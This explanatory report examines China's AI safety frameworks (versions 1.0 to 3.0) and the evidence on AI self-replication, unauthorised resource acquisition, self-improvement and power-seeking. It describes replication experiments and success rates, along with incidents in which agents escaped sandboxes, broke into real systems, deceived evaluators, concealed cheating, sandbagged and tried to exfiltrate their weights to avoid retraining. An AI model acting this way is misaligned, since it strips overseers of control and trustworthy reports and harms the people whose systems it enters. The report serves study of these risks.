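Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the new version a "major leap" in the logic of governance. Wang argued in a commentary on the CAC's website that the aim had changed from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. The framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and, in the long run, the survival of humanity.

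Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who specialises in cybersecurity, read it in much the same way. According to Hong, the new principle has to guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival. In an explainer that Sheehan and Singer cite, Hong called the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates and wrote that it had brought existential risks into policy. Hong's examples were the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour.

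The CAC guided the work on the framework and published Wang's commentary on its own site, so the favourable verdict is unsurprising. The commentary is more useful as evidence of what the regulator was willing to publish, which by 2025 included explicit mention of human extinction as a policy concern.

Outside observers Sheehan and Singer also saw a deeper treatment of catastrophic risk, but they were more cautious about its priority among nearly thirty risks. They expected control of politically sensitive content, which had driven China's binding AI rules until then, to remain the higher priority. They also judged that China still gave more weight to development than to risk, both in what officials said and did.

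Sheehan and Singer concluded that the passage was written mainly for a domestic audience, although TC260 publishes an English translation of each version of the framework and presents it as a contribution to China's Global AI Governance Initiative. The CAC released Framework 2.0 during a domestic event, Cybersecurity Week, though the United Nations General Assembly was only a week away. The first version had also led to work on standards. Four months after it appeared, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out.

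That record is less reassuring for loss of control. The standards that Sheehan and Singer describe as finished and in force cover the labeling of AI-generated content. Labeling addresses the older concern with information and does nothing to stop an AI system from copying itself.

In a May 2026 podcast conversation, ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Sheehan recalled asking some of the people involved in Framework 2.0, when it came out, what its new language on safety meant. They replied that the subject was on the agenda but that they did not yet know what they thought about it. This account is second-hand and the people are anonymous, but it fits the text well. TC260 had described an extreme outcome and named an emergency switch, but had written little about what lay between them.

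Sheehan also pointed to a newer working group on technical standards for AI safety. Zhou Bowen leads the group and heads the Shanghai laboratory where Wang works, which Sheehan considers one of the more safety-minded organisations in China. If detailed standards on loss of control appear, this group is a likely source.

### From the standards committee to Xi Jinping

Chinese leaders had talked about "controllable" AI long before Framework 1.0, but they seem to have been thinking of national security and China's sovereign control over the technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that senior party leaders had for years used the phrase "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", in contexts that suggested this meaning. An AI system could be controllable in that sense if China owned the chips and the code, even if nobody could predict what the system would do.

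Scientists helped bring the other meaning to the leadership. Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, on AI in April 2025. Three months later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Zheng warned that recursive self-improvement could lead to a loss of control, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* on the conference. Framework 1.0 had not included this behaviour, and Framework 2.0 came out two months after the conference. It is not publicly known whether Zheng gave the Politburo the same warning.

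The subject came up more often in 2026. By early February, AI Safety in China had reported that state media mentioned "loss of control" after another study session of the top leadership. On 10 February the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, Hu Naying's institute, released a new version of its safety benchmark for AI models. According to AI Safety in China, the tests now covered self-awareness, deception and loss of control. A state research institute was thus trying to measure self-awareness, which had earlier appeared as a clause in a scenario, although a test can only show how a model behaves or describes itself. In May the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which name "operational loss of control" as a risk.

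In June Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranking official, warned at the Summer Davos meeting in Dalian that humanity could end up "losing control" if governments were slow to regulate AI, according to the OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026). The OECD used AI to write that summary, so the quoted words may not be exact.

President Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in July 2026, the first time he had attended. According to The Straits Times, he asked the authorities to pay close attention to both the intrinsic and the derivative risks of AI, and said that AI should "always remain under human control".

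The first point uses the framework's terms for classes of risk. The speech is the most likely source of the sentence on human control that appears in both Zhong's commentary and Framework 3.0.

In the Reuters account, Xi did not mention self-replication, power-seeking or any other specific behaviour. His call for human control is broad enough to cover both a runaway superintelligence and a bank whose staff have stopped checking its software. After the speech, officials who wanted money or staff for work on loss of control could cite the president's authority, whereas before they had only a technical document with no legal force.

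### The CAC's statement of 1 September 2026

On 1 September 2026, two weeks before the release of Framework 3.0, the CAC held a press conference about that year's Cybersecurity Week. Wang Lihong, a deputy director of its Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, told state television that AI faced five main kinds of safety and security risk. Guangming Online (光明网) published the full account as *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026), and the China News Service's site (中新网, 2026) ran it under the same headline.

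Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* published Brief 28 on 10 September under the headline "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks". This almost certainly refers to the statement above, which was an official's answer to a reporter. The headline attributes the list to the CAC and can give the impression of a new policy document.

Wang Lihong's second point includes loss of control. Some of the most advanced models have become much better at finding software flaws, which makes cyberattacks easier and disrupts defences based on fixed rules and patching. Wang then described recent incidents at several large technology companies, in which agents bypassed their sandboxes during safety tests, evaded limits and attacked real systems outside the test. Wang concluded that the risk of an extreme loss of control requires a high degree of vigilance.

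In the two frameworks, TC260 wrote about what AI might do in the future after an unexpected leap in intelligence, whereas Wang spoke of a leap in capabilities that had already happened and an extreme risk that was now emerging (*xianxian*, 显现). Wang did not mention self-awareness, self-replication or the struggle for control of humanity, only unauthorised access to other people's systems. Such access counts as resource acquisition, and investigators can check for it in server logs.

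Wang's evidence does not fully support the word "extreme". The incidents showed that agents could get out of a test environment and into other systems, but not that people were unable to stop them afterwards. A cybersecurity official has good reason to worry about such escapes alone, but going from them to an extreme loss of control requires an inference about what more capable systems might do.

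Wang said that AI makes it easier to enter fields such as biology and genetics, where the ethical risks are high, and that this could lead to research that crosses ethical lines. The statement does not mention weapons or epidemics, so the biological risk it describes is milder than Concordia AI's headline might suggest. Sheehan and Singer had found a similar warning about research ethics in Framework 2.0, which dealt with biological weapons separately.

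The other three points concern flaws in the technology, agents with far-reaching access to a user's computer, and "technological hegemony". Wang's example of an agent was OpenClaw, a program that became very popular early in 2026 and can run commands directly on a user's machine. The worry is that attackers will take over such an agent and use it to spy or break into a network. The agent would then be under the attacker's control instead of its owner's, so a human would still control it.

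Wang accused unnamed countries of technological hegemony, saying they used export controls to block supplies and published false test reports to discredit other countries' models. The claim about test reports is in some tension with Wang's second point, which relies on companies' disclosures about their own safety tests. Wang did not say how to tell a false report from a reliable one. This matters in practice for China because the British AI Security Institute had found in August that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could get around its test sandbox.

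### Where the wording came from

TC260 cites no research for its 2024 sentence, and nobody involved has publicly explained who wrote it. The list of resources, replication and power resembles the instrumental goals that Omohundro and Bostrom described, but the drafters may not have taken it from them. Chinese scientists and state media were, however, discussing the same research in the months before.

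The closest link in time is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), a paper published in *Science* in May 2024 that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Three people with senior posts at Tsinghua University in Beijing co-wrote it: the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, and the public policy scholar Xue Lan. Their involvement makes it hard to classify the idea as either Western or Chinese.

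The paper reached a much wider audience two months later, when Xinhua, the state news agency, published an article on 17 July 2024 about the risks of AI agents that might deceive people, get around safety measures and escape human control. AI Safety in China notes that the article referred to the *Science* paper and to work by Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard University. TC260 released Framework 1.0 less than eight weeks later. Its drafters almost certainly knew about these risks, but this does not prove that they drew on the paper or the Xinhua article.

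Other contacts came too late to have influenced Framework 1.0. Yao, Zhang, Bengio and Hinton met other scientists in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024 and called on governments to prepare for catastrophic AI risks, but the framework came out the day after the meeting ended. Hinton discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials around the time of the Shanghai conference in July 2025, early enough to have influenced Framework 2.0, but there is no public record of what they said.

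The best-documented link between Western researchers and the CAC came later still, through a report on AI governance for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the report with about 40 other experts. According to AI Safety in China, it covers loss of control as AI approaches superintelligence, and risks to "even human survival". It came out after Framework 2.0, so it could have influenced only Framework 3.0.

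Chinese calls for human control of AI predate 2024. The Carnegie Endowment traces official interest in the safety of advanced AI to September 2021, when an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology issued its *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*. The norms said that AI should always remain under human control and that people should be able to stop a system at any time. Before that, a paper and lectures by the computer scientist Gao Wen had shown that influential Chinese scientists were thinking about catastrophic risks.

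Xi's 2026 formula therefore had a Chinese precedent almost five years old, whether or not it influenced the wording. The origin of the scenario in which an AI gathers resources and copies itself is less certain. The scenario also includes self-awareness, which neither Omohundro nor Bostrom put on their lists of instrumental goals. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that TC260 translated a Western list.

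## What tests and incidents showed about the four behaviours

Three months after TC260 listed self-replication among the possible dangers of future AI, computer scientists in Shanghai reported that existing systems could already replicate themselves. Self-replication is now the best measured of the four behaviours. Most evidence on resource acquisition comes from tests that went wrong, most evidence on self-improvement comes from AI companies describing their own work, and there is little direct evidence of power-seeking.

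### The Fudan experiments

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments at Fudan University with two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The researchers connected each model to software that let it plan and run commands on a computer, told it to replicate itself, and did not intervene. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 produced a working copy in nine of ten trials and Meta's Llama 3.1 in five of ten. Neither model refused in any trial. In one failed trial, the system shut down the program that was running its own model.

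These results are dated, since both models are from 2024. In the ten counted trials, the copy ran on the same machine as the original, although the team had earlier seen a system copy itself from one machine to another on a local network.

A larger study followed in March 2025. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models in ten trials each. It defined replication more carefully, requiring the copy to run on a separate device, do everything the original could do, and keep working if someone switched the original off. Eleven models managed this at least once. The best two succeeded in seven of their ten trials, and a model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good PC, succeeded in three.

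More capable models succeeded at replication more often. The correlation between success rate and score on a general benchmark was 0.69, and no model that averaged below 39 on that benchmark succeeded. This suggests that replication did not need special training and came with general skill at using a computer.

The phrase "no human intervention" in the paper's title applies only to what happened after a trial began. The researchers told each system to copy itself and gave it login details for a service that supplied the second machine, which was another isolated environment on the same server. Pan and colleagues disclose this setup. They treat acquiring resources and replicating as separate abilities, and they wanted to measure replication.

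Pan and colleagues also tried some harder scenarios with a single model. In one, the system read a notice that the old version would be shut down and replaced. It had been told to analyse the notice and try to keep the system and its ongoing processes running during the upgrade. It copied itself to another server. Pan and colleagues present this as replication without explicit instructions. Nobody told the system to replicate, but an instruction to keep the system running comes quite close. They give no success rates for these scenarios, so it is unclear how often the model would do this.

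### Why Western companies reached a different conclusion

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own models in 2024 and early 2025 and reported little risk of self-replication. Pan and colleagues wrote that they had followed the same protocol and found the opposite. The protocols were broadly similar, but the tasks differed. The comparison below also includes METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

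| | Fudan | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a machine | Login to a local service, with details supplied | Google's cloud | A local container, with a Bitcoin wallet for authentication | Amazon's cloud |
| Model to install | Its own | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B | GPT-J |
| Agent software to install | Its own | A ready-made web-browsing agent | None | One that the system had to write |

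The Western testers split replication into component tasks and asked the system to install another developer's model. Pan and colleagues at Fudan asked the system to make an exact copy of itself, carrying out the whole process from start to finish. They regard their test as the more serious one because an exact copy could copy itself in turn, whereas an installed Mistral 7B probably could not.

Their task was easier in some ways, though. The system's files, including scripts for starting the model, were in its working folder. OpenAI graded the runs strictly, failing several in which its model had quietly installed an easier model instead of Mistral 7B.

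The choice of models matters even more. Fudan tested mainly open-weight models because the weights, the files that contain a model's parameters, had to be available to copy. OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers, so such a model would have to steal its weights first. A copy that still relied on the company's server would stop when the company switched the server off. Fudan's finding that several open models could copy themselves and the companies' claim that their own models posed little risk could therefore both be right.

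Pan and colleagues suspect another reason, that the companies' tests did not bring out their models' full abilities. Fudan's software made the model plan three steps ahead and reflect on what it was missing. The companies had published too little about their software for outsiders to compare the two. The suspicion is plausible because weaker models succeeded at Fudan, but differences between the tasks could also explain the results.

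Whether AI had crossed a "red line" depended largely on how people defined it. Bengio, Hinton, Yao and other scientists signed a statement saying that no AI system should be able to copy itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The Fudan systems had no assistance during the trials, but they did have approval, because the researchers had told them to copy themselves. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the systems could copy themselves, but much weaker evidence that they tend to.

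### Later measurements of self-replication

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a broader test called RepliBench. Its 20 evaluations cover four stages: obtaining a model's weights, getting computing power, installing a copy, and keeping that copy running. The tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had exceeded 60%. They were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install copies of themselves and to keep access to the machines.

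To escape in the real world, a model would have to complete every stage in sequence without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time. AISI tested models on simplified versions of the real tasks and thought that models were unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory. It had not seen any model try to replicate spontaneously.

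*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, came closer to testing tendency. Zhou Bowen, who leads the Chinese working group on AI safety standards, is a co-author. Each model had to keep an online service available. The model itself was part of the service, and an automatic process kept shutting down running instances of it. The instructions did not mention replication.

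Eighteen of the 21 model variants launched additional instances in at least some trials. Most added them to the original group, where the automatic process removed them again. To escape, a variant had to use a separate group that the process would not affect, and 14 of the 21 never did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 70% of trials, DeepSeek-V3 in 50% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 40%.

Some models also went well beyond what the task required. Claude Sonnet 4 aimed for more than three instances in 90% of trials, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 80%. Gemini completed the escape in only 20% of trials, and Liu and colleagues call its behaviour especially dangerous because it used many resources and still mostly failed.

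It is less clear that the models were acting to preserve themselves. Liu and colleagues describe them as facing a threat to their existence, but a human administrator with the same instructions might also start a few more servers. The models had permission to manage the service and did not have to break into anything. They were also fairly old, as the newest dated from mid-2025, whereas other parts of the same report cover models such as GPT-5.2.

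In May 2026, the non-profit Palisade Research combined copying with a break-in, which none of the studies above did. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a deliberately weak server and install a working model there. The Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen.

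| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
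| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

The rise from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 took nine months, during which companies were giving replication less weight in their capability thresholds. GPT-5.4 and the smaller Qwen3.6-27B score the same only when refusals are excluded. Counting all runs, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 15% and Qwen3.6-27B in 27%. Refusals offer weaker protection with open-weight models, since anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

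Air and colleagues also let Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to the next. Given a single instruction, it broke into three servers in turn and left a working copy of itself on each. The chain, including the starting machine, ran through Canada, the United States, Finland and India. It took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped the model. They note that organisations typically take ten days to detect an intrusion.

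The targets were easy, however. Each had one simple weakness and none of the defences that companies normally use, and the agents knew which machine to attack. The machines also needed powerful graphics processors, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines would probably be the main obstacle to replication in the real world.

The newest measurement suggests that this obstacle may not last. On 12 October 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reported experiments at Anthropic with small models and cheap devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

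Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and think that small replicators could follow soon afterwards. They expect these replicators to spread slowly, taking days to double in number, but to be hard to stop because there would be no central computer to switch off.

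### Access that nobody had granted

The models scored highly on RepliBench's tests of obtaining money and computing power, but people had asked them to do this. In the main incidents of 2026, agents took access or information that nobody had offered them.

The best-known incident is the July break-in at Hugging Face, when OpenAI's models left a hacking test to look for material about the test. On 21 September the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviewed the case in its first thematic brief, whose title refers to the risk of losing human control. *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (Qingzhou Radio and Television, 2026), from a Chinese municipal broadcaster, summarises the panel's findings. The agents set up communication between environments that were meant to be isolated from each other, deceived their evaluators, and tried to cover up their cheating. Then they broke into Hugging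 Face. People had set the agents' goal but had not told them to take any of these steps.

The deception arguably matters more for loss of control than the break-in, because overseers lose the chance to correct an agent that goes out of bounds if it hides its actions. Liu Dian of Fudan University told the broadcaster that Hugging Face did not know at first who was attacking it and had considerable trouble defending itself.

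The panel reviewed a single case that OpenAI had already disclosed, so the brief does not show how common such behaviour is, but it did change the discussion. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University who attended events around the UN General Assembly that week, said that people had mostly explored these risks through scenarios and now had real cases to investigate. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, told the Security Council that loss of control was moving from theory to reality.

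Two days after the brief, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that in June an OpenAI agent had entered a government portal for health insurance statistics without authorisation and opened both public and non-public files. According to Qingzhou Radio and Television, OpenAI did not tell the Australian authorities until 10 September, when it emailed a public mailbox. The portal's owners may not have known for nearly three months that they needed to check what the agent had seen.

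On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the institute's research systems during a routine test of hacking skills. This was the test in which agents took unauthorised actions in about 8% of runs, and they directed those actions at real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, explains that the agents had open internet access and that testers had disabled some safety filters. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

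Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI reported that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own October assessment. The trade publication SecurityBrief UK adds that an agent tried to leave hidden commands for other AI systems to find, and that some agents seemed to build on material that others had left in public places.

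These agents did not have to escape from anything, because AISI had given them internet access. This is an important difference from the Hugging Face case. Waseem Ahmed, an engineer who commented on the incident for SecurityBrief UK, argued that the agent had not "gone rogue" in the popular sense, and that its deception was a by-product of trying to solve a hard problem. His description is fair but hardly reassuring, since Omohundro and Bostrom had predicted this kind of behaviour from systems with harmless goals.

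In its October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not make attacks less frequent. When AISI asked about such an attack separately, the model often said it would be harmful. The model could evidently recognise the harm and still attack, which is the gap between knowledge and behaviour that Hu Naying had warned about.

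Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate alone therefore doesn't show whether they had become better behaved or behaved better because they suspected a test.

A Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, also proved able to get out of AISI's test sandbox in August. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of a later model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October. According to The Next Web, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. The stated aim was to limit misuse by people, so the change was not necessarily a response to AISI's finding.

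Chinese researchers have also tried to reproduce the incidents. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), where Hu works, found that under certain test conditions some leading models exceeded their authorisation and attacked real systems. Hu wrote for Xinhua that a model may widen the scope of its actions on its own when something blocks its goal.

Hu does not name the models, describe the conditions or give any rates, so nobody can compare CAICT's results with AISI's. The CAICT results still show that the behaviour does not depend on the set-up of one company or one British institute, and they make it harder for Chinese officials to dismiss the reports as foreign publicity.

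Hu divides the causes into malicious instructions from people, a model's own search for ways to reach its goal, and mistakes in setting up the environment. The remedy depends on the cause. Hu points out that telling a model not to use the internet is no substitute for cutting its connection, and a better-built test would have prevented some of these incidents whatever the model tended to do. Zeng Yi, who helped lead the World Internet Conference report, similarly said in the Qingzhou broadcast that solid guardrails and outside supervision would have prevented most of the cases.

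All this is good evidence that agents will sometimes take access or information they need for their current task. But breaking into a server to find the answers to a test is different from gathering resources for later use, which Bostrom expected capable agents to do.

### How much AI research AI now does

No experiment comparable to the replication tests exists for recursive self-improvement, because running one would mean carrying out recursive self-improvement. The nearest evidence is how much of their own research AI companies have handed over to AI.

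In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the systems under study helped produce the measurement. The rise is steep enough that moderate errors would not change its direction, but the exact percentage is less certain.

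The 26% figure is the share of the work that AI leads, not a measure of how much faster research has become. If that share took no time at all and the rest went on as before, research as a whole would be about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because supervision takes time and AI may lead the less important projects.

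OpenAI published a different measure on 18 November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. In October, researchers gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and the agents completed an estimated 46% of them without help, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code used to serve models to customers.

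Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, presumably ones that an agent has some chance of completing, so the 46% is not a share of all research at OpenAI. It is also a weak guide to longer projects. If a project required four such tasks in a row and no one corrected mistakes, an agent with a 46% chance at each would finish about 4% of the time. In practice people do correct mistakes, which is a large part of why the process is currently under human direction.

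The two companies' figures show that the step from human-led to AI-led research, which Good took for granted in his argument, has partly happened and is advancing within months. Neither figure gives a value for r, the number of times capability doubles with each doubling of research effort. Even if Claude led all of Anthropic's research, progress could still slow down if good ideas became harder to find or chips ran short.

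METR, an outside tester, provides a rough check on the trend by estimating how long a task can be, in human working time, before an agent fails half the time. In February 2026, Liu and colleagues cited an estimate that this length had been doubling about every seven months. In May, Air and colleagues cited a newer estimate of about four months. These estimates concern general ability at long tasks, which automated research depends on, so they are consistent with the companies' accounts but don't confirm their percentages.

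The "Uncontrolled AI R&D" chapter of the Shanghai laboratory's report covers a more modest subject than its title suggests. Liu and colleagues studied agents that store memories, build their own tools or rewrite the file containing their basic instructions. Agents that learned from their past work often picked up bad shortcuts, and reminding them about safety helped only a little.

By contrast, one agent that had spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, rewrote its instructions in a way that made other models harder to trick. In a test of only 30 cases, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B followed 33% of hidden malicious commands with these instructions, down from 53%. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the site's many posts about security, which they suspect people were involved in producing. An agent that edits its instructions changes its behaviour but does not build a more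 capable model, which is what the intelligence explosion requires.

### The thin evidence on power-seeking

None of the experiments and incidents described above clearly shows power-seeking. Clear evidence would be an agent that tried, without being prompted, to gain lasting influence over the people who oversee it. Mythos 5's fake accounts come closest, because the model used them to try to influence a real person. But it did so for a single task, and that person was an outsider with no authority over the model.

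Researchers therefore study proxies, which are behaviours that a power-seeking system would probably show but can have other causes. One is resistance to replacement. In a 2024 experiment, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. Air and colleagues report that the model then tried to copy its weights out in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control group. The model is now old, and the scenario was built to provoke the behaviour. The result shows that the tendency can appear, and the control group suggests that it seldom did without the provocation.

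Cheating is a more common proxy. AISI gave five leading models a set of hacking tasks in 2026 and looked for rule-breaking. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. A model that lies about its conduct makes oversight harder, whatever its reasons. But cheating need not mean that a model wants to take control. Training that rewards correct answers without checking how the model reached them could also produce it.

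A system might also hide its abilities to avoid restrictions, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found in 2025 that models could do this when told to, and that its methods for detecting it worked less well on harder tasks. It then searched more than 2,700 records of earlier tests and found no case of a model reasoning about deliberately doing badly. In a few cases, models noticed the test and behaved differently. AISI's search covered older models, so it does not contradict TC260's stronger claim in September 2026 that some models have sandbagged unprompted.

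Liu and colleagues found that when only 1–5% of a model's training examples were bad, the model could become dishonest on unrelated subjects. If this holds more widely, careless data preparation could teach a system to deceive its overseers even if it has no goal that deception would serve. Deception would then be weaker evidence of power-seeking than it first appears.

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitor tracks several of these risks over time by testing models independently of their developers. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. This would make sense if companies focused mostly on getting models to refuse dangerous requests, since that doesn't stop an agent from overstepping while it carries out a legitimate request.

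In August Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the monitoring platform on 19 July, so part of the rise could be due to changes in the tests. Such an index can also rise because models have become more capable, even if they are no more inclined to seek power.

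## What Framework 3.0 says about each of the four behaviours

In the 2024 and 2025 versions, TC260 put resource acquisition, self-replication and power-seeking into a single sentence about an AI system that turns against people. Framework 3.0 also describes some of these behaviours much earlier in the text, among the ordinary defects of AI models, and mentions recursive self-improvement in the preface.

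Framework 3.0 still classes the possibility that AI escapes human control as a derivative risk. In the introduction to part two, TC260 mentions this possibility last, says only that it "may even" (*shenzhi keneng*, 甚至可能) occur, and names none of the four behaviours. The introduction does not make clear whether the detailed list of derivative risks, which starts on page 12 of the Chinese text, repeats the 2025 scenario of a sudden leap in intelligence and self-aware AI. The comparisons below therefore cover the preface, the principles, the section on inherent risks, and the headings on agents, robots and cyberattacks.

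### Self-improvement as a trend already under way

On self-improvement, TC260 writes that AI has already shown a "self-accelerating" tendency, in which models and algorithms learn and optimise on their own and improve themselves recursively. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of this development will exceed what people can foresee and control. These remarks end a paragraph about the past year, which first covers products already on sale, such as work assistants and phones with built-in agents, and then their risks, such as more automated cyberattacks.

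The first half of that sentence presents AI self-improvement as a fact rather than a hypothesis, using the word "already" (*yi*, 已). The second half leaves open whether AI will outrun human control, using *huifou* (会否), "whether or not it will". Reporting that TC260 expects this outcome would therefore overstate the text.

The verb in the factual half is *xianxian*, which means that something has become visible but doesn't imply that the process is complete. Wang Lihong of the CAC had used the same word two weeks earlier for the risk of an extreme loss of control.

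TC260 gives no example or figure for the tendency, and its wording covers quite different things. An agent that edits its own instructions after each job is "learning and optimising on its own" in some sense. Recursive improvement is more demanding, because the improved system has to be better at making the next improvement. The figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published in the autumn of 2026 partly support the claim, because they show that AI did a growing share of their research under human direction. They do not show AI improving itself without people, so the factual half is defensible as a description of a trend but too strong if TC260 means that this already happens.

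"Speed and direction" are separate worries. I. J. Good's argument was mostly about speed. Direction is a problem because a developer could know which week its next model will be ready and still be unable to predict what the model will tend to do. TC260 also distinguishes foreseeing a development from controlling it. People might see one coming years ahead and still fail to stop it, for example because no company wants to slow down first.

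This is a change from the 2024 and 2025 scenarios, neither of which included self-improvement. In Framework 2.0, loss of control began with a sudden leap in intelligence. People can measure a trend while it is happening, but they notice a leap only afterward. The computer scientist Zheng Nanning had warned about recursive self-improvement two months before Framework 2.0 came out, so the idea was circulating in China at least a year before it appeared in the preface.

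Under data risks, TC260 also describes the opposite loop, in which training on synthetic data can make models worse. Developers generate this data artificially, often with another AI model. If they check it poorly and keep mixing it into their training sets, models drift away from real data and lose rare information. Errors build up, and performance may even decline. In the simple growth model, this corresponds to each round reducing capability.

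Both loops can exist at once. Much depends on whether anyone can tell good output from bad before it goes back into training. AI-generated material is fairly easy to filter in mathematics and software, where a computer can check a proof or run a program, but much harder in history or law. Self-improvement could therefore be fast in some fields while careless use of synthetic data makes models worse in others.

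Recursive self-improvement does not appear in the section on inherent risks, where TC260 lists flaws in the technology. That makes sense, since developers want better models and pay for the research. But the omission also means that the behaviour, though prominent in the preface, has no number in the classification of risks that TC260 uses to organise its countermeasures.

### Taking resources to finish a task

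Resource acquisition appears in item 2.1.1(d), under the heading "behaviour deviating from expectations" (行为偏离预期). Framework 3.0 says a model may break rules, obtain system permissions and external resources on its own without authorisation, and get around safety protections to complete a task or reach a goal. The model may even deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

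Framework 3.0 lists a model taking resources nobody gave it as the last of four "model safety risks". The other three are false output, unreliable safety mechanisms, and attacks that hide malicious commands in a model's input. These three are everyday problems for anyone who runs a chatbot. In the introduction to part two, the committee calls the defects in this class inevitable. By listing the taking of resources here, the committee classifies it as a defect in the model.

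The phrase about acquiring external resources autonomously was already in the scenarios of 2024 and 2025. Three things around it are different in item 2.1.1(d):

- *The motive.* TC260 gave no reason in the earlier scenarios why an AI would want resources. Now the reason is the task itself.
- *Permissions.* The committee now names system permissions, such as a password or an administrator's rights, beside resources.
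- *Authorisation.* The words "without authorisation" separate the fault from normal work, since an agent that rents a server with its owner's approval also acquires a resource.

Suppose a company asks an agent to finish a large data analysis overnight. The agent runs out of computing time, finds an employee's access key in a shared folder, and uses it to rent more machines and finish the job. It has taken a permission and a resource to do what its user wanted, which fits item 2.1.1(d) easily. The earlier scenario would hardly have helped anyone recognise this behaviour, because few people would see it as the start of a struggle for control of humanity.

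The new motive also brings the Chinese text closer to Omohundro and Bostrom, who argued that resources are useful for almost any goal. In Cao's article, Shao Pengming of Shenzhen Technology University similarly observes that the models in the incidents of summer 2026 broke restrictions, collected credentials and looked for weaknesses to complete their tasks, rather than attacking at random. TC260 does not go as far as Bostrom, because its item covers resources a model takes for its current task but leaves out those it might gather for later.

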